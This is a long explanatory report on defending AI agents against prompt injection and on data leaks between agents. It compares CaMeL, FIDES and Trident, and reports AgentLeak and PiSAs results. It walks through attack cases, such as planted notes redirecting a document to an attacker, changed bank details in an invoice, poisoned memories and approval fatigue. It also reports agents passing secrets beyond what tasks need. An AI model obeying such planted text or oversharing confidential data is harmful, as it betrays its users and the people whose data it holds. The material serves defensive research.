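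When a trader asks an assistant to prepare them for tomorrow's open, nobody can say beforehand which files it will need. The 9/11 Commission made a similar objection to the need-to-know rule. Broad permissions would repeat the mistake at Teixeira's unit, while narrow ones could keep the assistant from a document whose importance nobody had foreseen. The assistant could request more access as it works, with each request logged, as the Commission proposed for analysts. But a request may come from a planted instruction, so the gateway should grant it only for a reason that does not come from the assistant.

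Hardy's remedy runs into the same difficulty. In the compiler, separate pieces of code wrote the statistics and the debugging output, so a programmer could give each the right capability. When an assistant reads a stranger's email and then forwards a file, the user's request and the stranger's text have both shaped a single choice, and no separate piece of code acts for the stranger. Capabilities can still limit which files the assistant can forward, but to stop the stranger from influencing the choice, a designer has to keep the email away from the model that makes the choice.

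## Does splitting an AI agent into a planner and a reader stop planted instructions?

Splitting an agent into a planner and a reader stops planted text from affecting which actions the agent takes, if the planner never receives the text. The text can still change the details of an action, such as the address an email goes to, so newer designs also check where each detail came from. In tests these checks have blocked almost every attack, but agents that use them fail many ordinary tasks.

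### Why one model is not enough

A language model reads requests and documents as one stream of tokens, so developers can put markers around the untrusted parts and train the model to ignore any instructions inside them. But nothing outside the model enforces that separation. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, persistent attackers have consistently got past such markers. Filters that search documents for hidden instructions have also failed against attackers who adapt to them.

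An agent often can't tell from wording alone whether an instruction is legitimate, because that depends on whether the sender has the authority to give it. If a supplier's email says "Please pay this invoice by Friday", the user may well want the agent to pay, but the same sentence from a fraudster is an attack.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) recommends assuming that anyone who gets text into a model's context controls everything the model then does, including its tool calls. Many planted instructions fail in practice, but a designer who makes this assumption doesn't have to predict which ones. Under this assumption, a model that has read a stranger's text must have no tools that could do harm. The simplest safe agent never receives the results of its own actions. For example, it can open a web page for the user but cannot read it. This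 protects the agent from planted text but also prevents it from summarising an email.

### Two models and a variable

The programmer Simon Willison proposed a less restrictive design, the dual-model pattern, in April 2023. Its planner receives the user's request and calls tools. Its reader processes emails, web pages and other untrusted text, and has no tools.

When the reader summarises an email, ordinary software stores the summary in a named variable, such as "$email-summary-1", and gives the planner only the name. The planner can then have the software show the summary to the user. A planted instruction might corrupt the summary, but it can't reach the planner, and the reader has no tools to carry it out.

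Two years later, in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explained a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers had found in the pattern. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The planner sets out five steps: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document and send it. An attacker who can edit the notes adds a line that makes the reader return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The agent still carries out all five steps in the right order, but it sends the document to the attacker.

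*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control flow (which actions run and in what order) from data flow (the values those actions use). The dual-model pattern protects only control flow. The altered invoice that Girrens and Wang describe exploits the same lack of protection for data flow.

### CaMeL checks where each value came from

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps the two models and adds a check on data flow. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, the planner writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, ordinary software that runs a program step by step, carries out the plan and records where each value came from, which other values it depends on and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks this record against a policy.

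The table follows Bob's request through these steps.

| Step in the program | What the interpreter records or checks |
|---|---|
| Open the meeting notes | The notes are untrusted, because other people can edit them |
| Have the reader extract the document's name | The name depends on the notes, so it is untrusted |
| Have the reader extract Bob's address, in the form of an email address | The address depends on the notes, so it is untrusted |
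| Fetch the document | The document has its own list of permitted readers, and the choice of document depended on the notes |
| Send the document to the address | The policy asks whether the user trusts this recipient, and whether the recipient may read the document |

The attacker's address fails the last check, so the interpreter refuses to send the document or asks the user. Bob's real address came from the same notes and has the same record, so it passes only if it is also on a list of known contacts or the user approves it. The attacker's address fails because CaMeL treats everything in the notes as lacking authority, not because it detects the attack.

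A policy can be very short. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which checks CaMeL's plans before they run, quotes one that blocks a password change unless the new password came from the user.

Researchers often test these systems on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, with attacks planted in the data. When *SecureClaw* (2026) ran CaMeL's published code on it, none of 629 attacks succeeded. But the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack.

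The policies cause many of these failures. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on policy checks halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed. Planning causes other failures. *CaMeLoT* found that 22 of the 97 tasks failed because the plan did not do what the user wanted. An ordinary agent can try something else when a file is not as expected, but CaMeL's planner has to allow for such surprises before the program starts.

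Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL labels a value when a line of the program changes it, so it can miss information that a program reveals by skipping a line. It also doesn't track the code that reruns failed programs. An attacker would struggle to exploit the first gap, since the planner writes the program from the user's request, but CaMeL cannot guarantee noninterference while that gap exists. Garby and colleagues built a small programming language with a computer-checked proof that secrets cannot leak through skipped lines, although an observer may still learn something from whether a program finishes. Attacks on an agent written in this language succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks.

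Advance planning is harder still when an agent works by clicking and typing on a screen. The planner cannot see the screen, so it must write a branch for everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice or a failed login. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such tasks and found that its plans grew from about 5 tool calls to 41. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent could do, the split version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% at least once in five attempts. The extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one worked.

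### FIDES and labels that spread

FIDES, from Microsoft, gives every piece of data two labels. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, explain that an integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, while a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Data made from several sources takes the strictest combination of their labels. For example, if Ann, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both:

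{Ann, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}.

The summary is untrusted if either file is. FIDES can then enforce two rules before a tool call. An action with serious consequences must come from a trusted context, and information can go only to people on its list of permitted readers.

The second rule limits what an attacker can achieve, but it does not prevent prompt injection. A planted instruction could still make the agent send permitted information to a permitted reader.

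The planner's context needs labels too, and once it contains a stranger's email, everything the planner does afterwards counts as untrusted. Researchers call this label creep. Costa and colleagues measured its effect by adding label checks to an ordinary agent that had no separate reader. The share of tasks the agent completed fell from 75% to 37% in the office accounts, from 99% to 38% in banking and from 93% to 20% in Slack. It did not fall in travel, where the policy let the agent use many tools even after it had read untrusted text.

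FIDES slows the spread by hiding data in variables, but only data that would make the context's label stricter. The planner might receive an email's date, for instance, while the body stays in a variable. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), this keeps the planner's context untainted and lets the agent go on using its tools. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES plans one step at a time, so the planner can respond to any results it is allowed to see.

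Sometimes the planner has to learn something from untrusted text. Suppose a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them proposes a meeting. The planner asks the reader whether there is a proposal and accepts only yes or no. The answer comes from untrusted emails, but a policy may let the planner act on it because one bit is too little to hold an instruction. The planner then has the reader put the time and guests into a variable and passes it to the calendar. An attacker could still cause a false "yes" or choose the meeting time.

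Treating untrusted data as trusted under a rule like this is called endorsement. The corresponding step for secrets is declassification, in which a rule allows some of the secret data to be released. Many designers call both steps declassification.

Narrower releases are safer. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes releasing one checked value to one field. For example, when a software test fails, its log may name the faulty file. Trusted code checks the name and allows it into the field for the file to edit, but nothing in the log can choose the tool or mark the edit as approved. Limiting only the length of a value gives less protection. Willison doubts that a 30-character limit on function names is safe, because a dangerous command can fit within it.

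Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Against an ordinary agent, 152 attacks succeeded. Hiding data in variables reduced this to 21. Some attacks still succeeded because the planner could choose to open a variable and read the planted text. With the policy checks on, no attacks succeeded, and FIDES completed about 50% of the tasks, averaged over the four environments, compared with 84% for the ordinary agent without checks. The test did not include yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't show how safe it is to release information that way.

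FIDES also does not guarantee full noninterference. It stops secret data from flowing directly to people who aren't authorized to read it, but an observer could still infer something about the data from which tools the agent calls. Costa and colleagues judged full noninterference too restrictive because, after reading a secret, an agent could hardly use any tool with visible effects.

### Trident separates the rules as well

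In some tasks, the plan itself depends on untrusted text. *Trident* (2026) gives the example of a manager who forwards a caterer's email about a staff event. The user asks the agent to handle the requests in the email and to pay from the team account. Only the email shows whether there is a bill to pay or a question to answer, so CaMeL could not write the full plan in advance.

Trident divides this work among three models. The planner chooses the actions, the reader processes the email, and a third model writes the policy for the task. The policy writer receives the user's request, the list of tools and an administrator's general rules. It finishes before the agent reads the email, and it does not receive the planner's later requests because planted text might have shaped them. A reference monitor, which contains no language model, checks the output of all three.

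In the caterer's case, the administrator's rules allow payments of up to $5,000 to suppliers whose details are on file. The policy writer narrows this to a single payment. The reader then reports to the planner whether the email contains an invoice and which of three suppliers sent it. The amount stays in a variable, and the account number comes from the company's own records.

If an attacker adds "our bank details have changed" to the email, the policy blocks the payment to the new account because it does not accept account numbers from emails. But the amount has to come from the email, since no trusted record contains it. An attacker could therefore inflate the bill up to the $5,000 limit, although the money would still go to the real caterer.

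Trident also limits how much the reader's answers can influence the planner. Whether there is an invoice costs 1 bit, and a choice among three suppliers costs log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. An influence budget β covers such answers. A feedback budget σ covers other signals that an attacker might affect, such as whether a tool call failed. If everything else stays the same, including the models' random choices, an attacker can bring about at most

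2^(β + σ)

different sequences of visible actions. If both budgets are zero, planted text cannot change the sequence at all. A computer has checked the proof.

This limit is loose at realistic settings. The median run on tasks like the caterer's used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for feedback, depending on the model. A run of 24 bits in total allows about 17 million sequences. All of them must satisfy the administrator's rules, which provide most of the protection. An attacker needs only one bit if one of the two permitted branches is harmful. In the main experiments the budgets were too large to stop anything, so the results come from hiding text, enforcing policies and asking users.

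Keeping the policy writer away from untrusted text seems to matter. *Trident* also tested Progent, a system that updates its policy as tool results arrive, on tasks like the caterer's. When the user approved every update, attacks succeeded in 7% to 42% of runs, depending on the model.

### Attack rates, completed tasks and cost

*Trident* tested all these designs with the same models. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 on AgentDojo and on ReplanInject, a new benchmark of 45 tasks. In 43 of these tasks, part of the plan has to depend on untrusted text. FIDES appears twice, with and without an option in its published code to ask the user about actions its policy would otherwise block. Attack rates assume that the user approves every request.

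| System | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed without an attack | AgentDojo: cost per run | ReplanInject: attacks that succeeded | ReplanInject: tasks completed under attack | ReplanInject: cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 34.1% | 82.5% | $0.012 | 68.1% | 20.2% | $0.013 |
| CaMeL | 0% | 42.3% | $0.034 | 0% | 9.8% | $0.063 |
| FIDES | 0.1% | 25.8% | $0.025 | 0.1% | 5.1% | $0.032 |
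| FIDES with approvals | 3.1% | 50.5% | $0.026 | 6.5% | 36.6% | $0.038 |
| Trident | 0.1% | 68.0% | $0.119 | 4.1% | 54.2% | $0.102 |

On ReplanInject, CaMeL and FIDES stop attacks largely by refusing to act. CaMeL completed the task in 116 of 1,215 runs. In 574 runs, its policy blocked a harmless action because the action depended on untrusted data. Trident completes far more tasks, but on AgentDojo it costs about ten times as much as an unprotected agent.

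Token use also depends on how often the planner runs. In the screen-based tests by Foerster and colleagues, the CaMeL design added about 1.9 times the unprotected agent's token use, while a FIDES version added about 30 times. FIDES sends the planner the whole history again at every step, whereas CaMeL's planner runs once.

The comparison favours Trident in some ways, since Trident's designers ran the tests and built ReplanInject around the kind of task Trident handles. FIDES also did much worse here than in Microsoft's own tests, which used a different model and an earlier version of the code. With another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, FIDES with approvals completed 75% of ReplanInject tasks under attack, while Trident completed 64%.

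### What the guarantees do not cover

Each design guarantees that the agent follows its policy, but the policy may be wrong. In the AgentDojo tests, one attack on Trident succeeded with the model gpt-oss-120b. The attack was an instruction to visit a web page, which the administrator's rules for Slack allowed in any task without approval, so the monitor worked correctly when it let the agent proceed. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's security likewise depends on people writing a separate, correct policy for each tool. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, finds such policies hard to get right and is nervous about asking ordinary users to write them.

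Harmful content can also pass through as permitted data. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to book a hotel and an attacker had planted praise for a different hotel in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, including the planted praise. AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack, although the policy allowed public reviews to reach the user. A planted line could also make the reader write an empty or misleading summary. The only remedy within the system is to stop showing people untrusted text, but many tasks require showing it.

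An attacker may instead mislead the reader about a fact the plan depends on. Foerster and colleagues showed that content on a web page could make the reader misreport what was on the screen, so that the program took a branch the planner had written for a different situation. Attacks got past both defences they tried, one of which compared the reader's report with the page's code and the other with a second model's output.

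Many designs ask the user when the policy cannot decide. Trident asked about once per attacked run on ReplanInject, and only between one in 18 and one in 11 of these requests showed the attacker's action. A user who has approved a dozen harmless requests may approve the next without reading it. No attack succeeded if the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. If the user approved everything, up to 4.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. An attack designed against Trident raised that rate for GPT-4.1 from 4.1% to 10%. In FIDES, an approval can also override the policy, so Microsoft's guarantee no longer covers that action. Trident refuses any action that breaks the administrator's rules, even if the user approves it.

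For some requests, no policy can separate the user's wishes from the attacker's. If a user writes "do what Jane's email says", every instruction in the email has the user's approval, including a planted one. ReplanInject has three tasks like this. When every request was approved, 14% to 28% of attacks on these tasks succeeded against Trident. Only the user knows which instructions to follow, though the administrator's rules can still limit the damage.

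### The case for better-trained models

Some researchers would put more effort into making models resist planted instructions. With no other defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack tested in *Trident* and completed 87% of the tasks when there was no attack. CaMeL with the same model completed 46%. On that benchmark, the split lowered task completion by about 40 percentage points and prevented no attacks that the model didn't already resist.

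Models also seem to be getting better quickly at resisting planted instructions. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, cite an OpenAI report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often against prompt injection as a model from four months earlier. *SecPO* (2026) trained a model on simulated attacks and found that it also resisted stronger attacks it had not been trained on. The paper concludes that "a model alone can be very robust", and notes that sandboxes have failed too, including some that people believed were guaranteed to be secure.

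The usual reply is that an attacker can keep trying. Willison argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because attackers look for the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A good score on a fixed benchmark does not measure how well a model resists an attacker who keeps trying. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack in AgentDojo, but 13% of those in ReplanInject succeeded.

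Shim and colleagues add that a model judging requests during a conversation with an attacker bases its decision on material the attacker helped to write. They tested a set of written rules that told an agent when to ask for consent before sharing private data. Earlier attacks had extracted 2% to 3% of the protected items. New attacks, which made the requests look like ordinary shared work, extracted 44% to 76% because the agent no longer recognised that the same rules applied. When Shim and colleagues moved the check into software that examined every attempt to write or share data, leaks fell to between 0% and 3.3%. The agent still completed 72% of legitimate tasks, compared with 76% for the best of the other defences. The software still depends partly on a model's judgement, because it uses a separate model to compare the protected records with what the agent is about to send.

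*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model. Nobody has proved this, and *SecPO*'s results count somewhat against it. The two papers still partly agree, since *SecPO* recommends sandboxes and detectors alongside robust models, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that better models help the other defences work.

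Whether a monitor's rules or the model's resistance to planted text matters more depends on the task. A company that pays suppliers can require every account number to come from its own records, and that rule holds even if an email misleads the model. A misleading summary of a research note involves no forbidden action or flow of data, so a monitor would not block it. The user then depends on the reader's resistance, which only a better model can improve.

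## Do separate AI agents keep sensitive data apart?

Developers often divide a job among several AI agents, each with its own role and data, mainly because specialised agents handle complicated work better. In the imaginary bank, one agent might take a client's request, another might check the deal files and a third might draft the reply. The agents exchange messages and write to shared memory. In tests, this division makes secrets less likely to appear in the final answer, but the agents routinely share more information with each other than the job requires, even when nobody is attacking them.

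### Clean answers and leaky messages

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that confirmed a patient's appointment. The confirmation revealed nothing it shouldn't have, but the agent's message to another agent, which verified the booking, contained the patient's complete medical record.

To measure how common this is, they wrote 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario typically has 29 sensitive fields, of which the task requires about three. Two specialists in each area decided which fields were necessary. A run counts as a leak if any other field appears, even as a paraphrase, in the final output, in a message between agents or in shared memory.

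Five models did every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent. This produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. The single agents leaked sensitive data in 43.2% of their final outputs, and the two-agent systems in 27.2%. But the two-agent systems also leaked data in messages between the agents in 68.8% of runs and in shared memory in 46.7%. Overall, 68.9% of two-agent runs leaked data in at least one place. The table shows the two-agent results for each model.

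| Model | Final output leaked | Messages leaked | Clean output, but a leak inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% |

In *AgentLeak*, an audit of final outputs would miss leaks in 41.7% of all runs, or about 60% of the runs that leaked (41.7 / 68.9). The paper incorrectly presents the 41.7% as the share of violations that such an audit would miss.

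Attacks made little difference to how often messages leaked, which was in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs with the strongest attacks. In a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks, also without attacks, messages leaked in only 28% to 35% of runs. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap to attacks in the main experiment, but their figures for runs without attacks contradict this. The rate probably depends heavily on the tasks and prompts, so 68.8% is a poor estimate for any particular product.

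Commercial filters usually sit at the edge of a system. In a separate set of scenarios, one such filter cut leaks in final outputs from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues then put a similar filter between the agents to remove fields the task did not need. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%.

### When is an internal message a leak?

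The two agents in *AgentLeak* belong to the same organisation, and in most runs no outsider sees what they write to each other. Many engineers would call sharing sensitive data in these messages internal processing, and El Yagoubi and colleagues accept that it is not a breach of confidentiality in the usual sense. They still count it as a leak because data-protection laws such as the EU's GDPR require organisations to use no more personal data than they need, and because the messages end up in logs that an intruder or a careless employee might open later.

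If one of the bank's agents works for the deal advisers and the other for the traders, an unnecessary detail in a message between them breaches the information barrier, even if no trader ever reads it. If both agents work for the deal advisers, it is a lapse in least privilege.

*AgentLeak* doesn't count it as exposure when a single agent holds all 29 fields in its context window, but it does when a coordinator passes one unnecessary field to its worker. In the comparison with a single agent, the rise from 43.2% to 68.9% therefore means that sensitive data turned up in more places. It doesn't show that more people could see the data. Nor does it show how much data there was, since one forbidden field counts the same as twenty. The improvement in final outputs is also uncertain, because the coordinator received more structured instructions than the single agent, which may have made its answers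 shorter.

### Newer models

All five models in *AgentLeak* date from 2024. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models on 265 workplace scenarios in which several coworkers use the same AI system. They labelled each piece of information by whether the task needs it and which coworkers may know it. For example, scheduling requires knowing that someone is busy from 10 to 11, but not that they have a medical appointment.

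The study compared a single agent that sees everything with two designs in which each colleague has a separate agent. In one, all messages go through a coordinator, and in the other, the agents contact each other directly. Every model had strong instructions to protect privacy.

| Model | Unneeded items passed on: one agent | With coordinator | Direct contact | Tasks done correctly: one agent | With coordinator | Direct contact |
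|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 18.1% | 11.4% | 83.3% | 71.2% | 71.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 15.6% | 11.9% | 76.3% | 33.7% | 41.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.5% | 35.3% | 19.7% | 78.5% | 54.1% | 57.8% |
| Average of all eight | 36.8% | 26.4% | 19.0% | 71.9% | 48.9% | 53.4% |

These percentages count pieces of information, not runs, so they can't be compared directly with *AgentLeak*'s. They still confirm that dividing the data reduces leaks and that a lot of useful work is lost as a result. Part of the reduction in leaks comes from agents sharing less of everything. But with direct contact, Claude Fable 5.1's agents gathered about a third less of the information they needed and passed on about 70% less of what they didn't need, so for that model the division held back unneeded information more than needed information.

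Between 10% and 34% of the items that a colleague was not allowed to know still reached that colleague's agent. The models were good at withholding irrelevant personal facts. When tested as a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol let through only 0.2% of these, but it let through 35.7% of private details attached to a fact the task needed and 42.9% of items that looked relevant but weren't. A takeover price, for example, would look relevant to almost any question a trader asks about the company.

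The software around the model also affects how often agents leak sensitive data. *AgentCIScope* (2026) found that agents built on Claude Opus 5 leaked it in 32.5% of tasks in one framework, Claude Code, and in 43.6% in another, OpenClaw. With repeated runs, the rates rose to 46.0% and 58.0%.

### Who receives the secret

*AgentLeak* used only two agents. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, reran 485 of its scenarios with up to ten. The share of scenarios with a leak somewhere stayed between 61% and 63%, but how the agents were connected affected who received the secret. Without any attack, it reached an agent outside the original pair in 35% of scenarios when six workers reported to one coordinator, about 45% when the agents could all contact each other, and 50% when they formed a hierarchy. This spread was no less common with four agents in direct contact than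 with ten, so the connections between agents mattered more than the number of agents.

Most leaks happened when one agent asked another to confirm something. The reply contained the secret 26% of the time. For every other kind of exchange, such as handing over a task or explaining a decision, the rate was at most 3%.

A filter that removes every sensitive value also removes those that the recipient needs. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter that alters a value only if the agent about to receive it lacks permission to see it. This cut disclosures to unauthorised recipients from 96.7% to 29.3%, close to the 28.3% achieved by removing every sensitive value. It also kept 94.1% of permitted disclosures, compared with 20.5% when every sensitive value was removed. Nearly all the remaining leaks were values that the filter's detector had failed to recognise. The permission check is ordinary software,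 but the detector relies partly on a language model, so the protection depends on how well that model recognises paraphrased secrets.

Two harmless messages can also reveal a secret together. Suppose one of the bank's agents sends the message "Project Heron closes on Friday" and another sends "Acme's lawyers are working on Project Heron". A filter that checks each message separately would pass both. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) demonstrates the problem with tables divided among agents, so that one agent can match customer numbers to names and another can match them to products. Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for the same effect in their more ordinary workflows and confirmed no cases among about 179,000 messages and combinations. The results probably differ because the tables were designed to have a common key, which a bank's project names also provide.

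### Does leakage multiply along a chain?

Some systems pass work along a chain of agents, each of which adds something from its own confidential data. In *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) asked how much the last agent's output can reveal about all the agents' confidential data if each agent reveals only a little about its own.

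Let Sᵢ be the secret of agent i and Oᵢ its output. Each agent's output may carry at most εᵢ bits about its own secret, so I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ. The secrets are independent of each other, and earlier secrets can influence an agent only through the previous agent's output. Under these assumptions, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri prove that for n agents

I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻¹ε₁ + 2ⁿ⁻²ε₂ + … + εₙ.

In calculating the limit on total leakage, an agent's contribution doubles for every agent that comes after it. With five agents that each leak at most 0.1 bits, the total could be as high as 3.1 bits. The paper concludes that leakage grows exponentially along the chain and that the first agents need the strictest controls.

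The bound is correct, but the doubling comes from the method of proof, which adds the earlier agents' leakage again at each step. The same assumptions give a much lower limit. Let Tᵢ be everything that agent i's output reveals about its own and all earlier secrets. It reveals at most εᵢ about its own. Whatever it reveals about earlier ones came through the previous agent's output, which contained at most Tᵢ₋₁. So Tᵢ ≤ εᵢ + Tᵢ₋₁, and adding up the steps gives

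I(Oₙ; S₁, …, Sₙ) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ.

That is 0.5 bits for the five agents instead of 3.1. Small leaks add up, so a long chain needs tighter limits on each agent than a short one. But the mathematics doesn't imply that leaks multiply, or that the first agent's leak is worse than the last one's.

The experiments used chains of two to five small open models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on medical and financial questions. For one model on the medical questions, the average estimated leakage per agent rose from 0.49 with two agents to 1.05 with five. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri treat this as support for the exponential bound. But the bound limits the total leakage in the final output, given how much each agent leaks, and they did not measure that total. The rise suggests that individual agents leak more in longer chains, which the bound does not explain.

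The researchers' remedy looks more useful. They trained the agents with a penalty for outputs that depended on the agents' own secrets. In the same test, average leakage fell to 0.06 with two agents and 0.14 with five, while accuracy on harmless questions fell by about six percentage points. A bank could use this method only if it could retrain its agents, which rules out most commercial models.

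### A division of labour that helped

Dividing up the work can also be a way to protect a secret. *1-2-3 Check* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a test in which people at a meeting discuss a secret about a colleague who joins later. The AI system must write a summary for everyone that includes the public business but omits the secret.

Their system has three agents. The first lists what happened at the meeting, the second marks each item as private or public, and the third writes the summary. They varied what the third agent could see. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o.

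| Design | Leaked the secret | Omitted public information |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 23.0% | 12.0% |
| One agent, working step by step | 2.0% | 32.5% |
| Three agents; writer sees the transcript and all items, with private ones marked | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Three agents; writer sees all items, with private ones marked, but no transcript | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| Three agents; writer sees only the items marked public | 15.0% | 8.5% |

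Leaks fell from 23.0% to 5.0%, a drop of 18 percentage points, or more than three quarters, rather than the 18% reported in the paper's summary. On a second test, about emails and other actions, the three-agent system improved privacy by 15 to 19 percentage points for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

Surprisingly, the writer leaked least when it could see everything and most, among these three-agent designs, when it saw only the public items. A writer without the transcript can leak only what the second agent has wrongly marked as public, but it has nothing to check those markings against. Much of the benefit for GPT-4o therefore seems to come from classifying the items in a separate step, which would also explain why a single agent working step by step leaked so little. The weaker model Llama 3.1 70B, however, leaked less when the private items were withheld. When its writer had the transcript, it leaked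 in 24.0% of summaries if it also received the private items, marked as such, and in 3.0% if it received only the public ones.

Li and colleagues counted leaks only in the finished summary. When GPT-4o's second agent marked private items instead of removing them, 83% of the messages it passed on contained private information. By *AgentLeak*'s definition, most of those messages would be leaks.

### Memory as a shared component

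Many agents keep notes between tasks so they don't have to ask for the same information again. If several agents can read the notes, the notes are a shared component. Even if only one agent can read them, they connect conversations that would otherwise be separate.

Gupta and colleagues gave each GPT-5.6 Sol agent a private memory and access to a shared one. The agents gathered 14 to 25 percentage points more of the information they needed and passed on less unneeded information in messages. But the rate at which they violated rules on who may know what rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. The agents had moved the information from their messages into the shared memory, where other people's agents could read it. A monitor that read only the messages would have recorded an improvement. In *AgentLeak*, by contrast, every leak into memory came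 with a leak in a message or the final output.

Memory can carry instructions as well as secrets, as in the attack that planted an instruction in ChatGPT's stored memories. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classes this as tampering with a trusted part of the system, because the app treated its memories as a record of the user's preferences. Closing the document or starting a new conversation would not have removed the instruction. A system could store each memory's source with its content, and not let memories from a stranger's document authorise any action.

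An assistant with long-term memory also needs a record of what it has read, like the one Brewer and Nash proposed for analysts. If it remembers one oil company's plans, giving it a fresh context window before it works for a competitor doesn't keep the two clients' data apart.

### One assistant over walled-off documents

A bank may buy one assistant for all its staff instead of building separate agents, and rely on the permissions its documents already have. When a trader asks about Acme, the assistant searches the bank's files, emails and chats with that trader's access rights. The search leaves out anything the trader isn't allowed to open, so that text doesn't enter the model's context window.

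Microsoft sells such an assistant, Copilot, and a product called Purview Information Barriers that divides staff into segments and blocks access between them. According to *Control 2.4*, an independent guide for financial firms last checked in June 2026, the barriers apply to Copilot's main chat, its features in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and SharePoint, and meeting summaries in Teams, Microsoft's messaging app.

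The guide also says that Channel Agent, an assistant shared by a group in a Teams channel, has a documented limitation. It does not support the barriers and may return content from the wrong side. The guide tells firms not to use it in any channel with members from both sides of a wall. A shared assistant is risky even without that limitation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent handling several people's requests in one context window cannot reliably track whose information is whose.

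The guide's list of covered products describes how they should behave and does not report test results. The guide advises firms to log in as an investment banker, ask Copilot for restricted research and check that it returns nothing. It also recommends testing a feature that, since March 2026, has added material from emails, meetings and chats to Copilot's answers without the user asking.

Software that works correctly can still put barriers in the wrong places. The segments come from staff records such as a person's department, so an adviser who changes desks keeps the old access until someone updates the record. In one mode, a person can belong to up to ten segments, and the barriers treat two people as compatible if they share any one of them. A bank that puts a trader and a deal adviser in the same project segment may therefore remove the barrier between them for other work too.

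The permissions also apply to documents, not to the information in them. If a deal adviser asks the assistant for a summary and saves it in a folder that traders can open, traders will be able to find the summary through the search unless it is labelled as confidential.

An assistant can send sensitive information to someone who should not have it, even when the user is allowed to open every document involved. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) reports on CI-Work, a set of 125 simulated office tasks in which leading models broke the rules on appropriate sharing at rates between 16% and 51%. In one task, an agent negotiating a software renewal told the supplier about the company's contingency budget and a planned acquisition. The agent needed internal files to negotiate, so a barrier between departments would not have prevented the leak. Wenjie Fu, the study's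 lead author, recommends filtering material before it reaches the model, according to who will receive the result. That works when the recipient is known at the start, as the supplier was here. An assistant that learns who the recipient is only after gathering information would need another check on the outgoing message.

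## What leaks through shared services, caches and hardware?

Two AI assistants that never exchange a message may still run on the same computers. Companies that sell access to a language model usually serve many customers from one pool of machines, and work done for one customer can speed up the reply to another. In 2024, customers of several commercial services could use this speed-up to find out what strangers had sent, and in 2026 this was still possible through some intermediaries. Shared support services have caused worse failures, because they can pass on authority as well as information.

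### How one service handles many customers

The provider's gateway sends a request to one of many machines, each with its own copy of the model. *Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes how each machine works in steps and processes pieces of several customers' prompts in the same step. Handling one prompt at a time would leave much of an expensive processor idle. The customers share a queue, a processor and often a cache, as well as the model's weights, which stay fixed.

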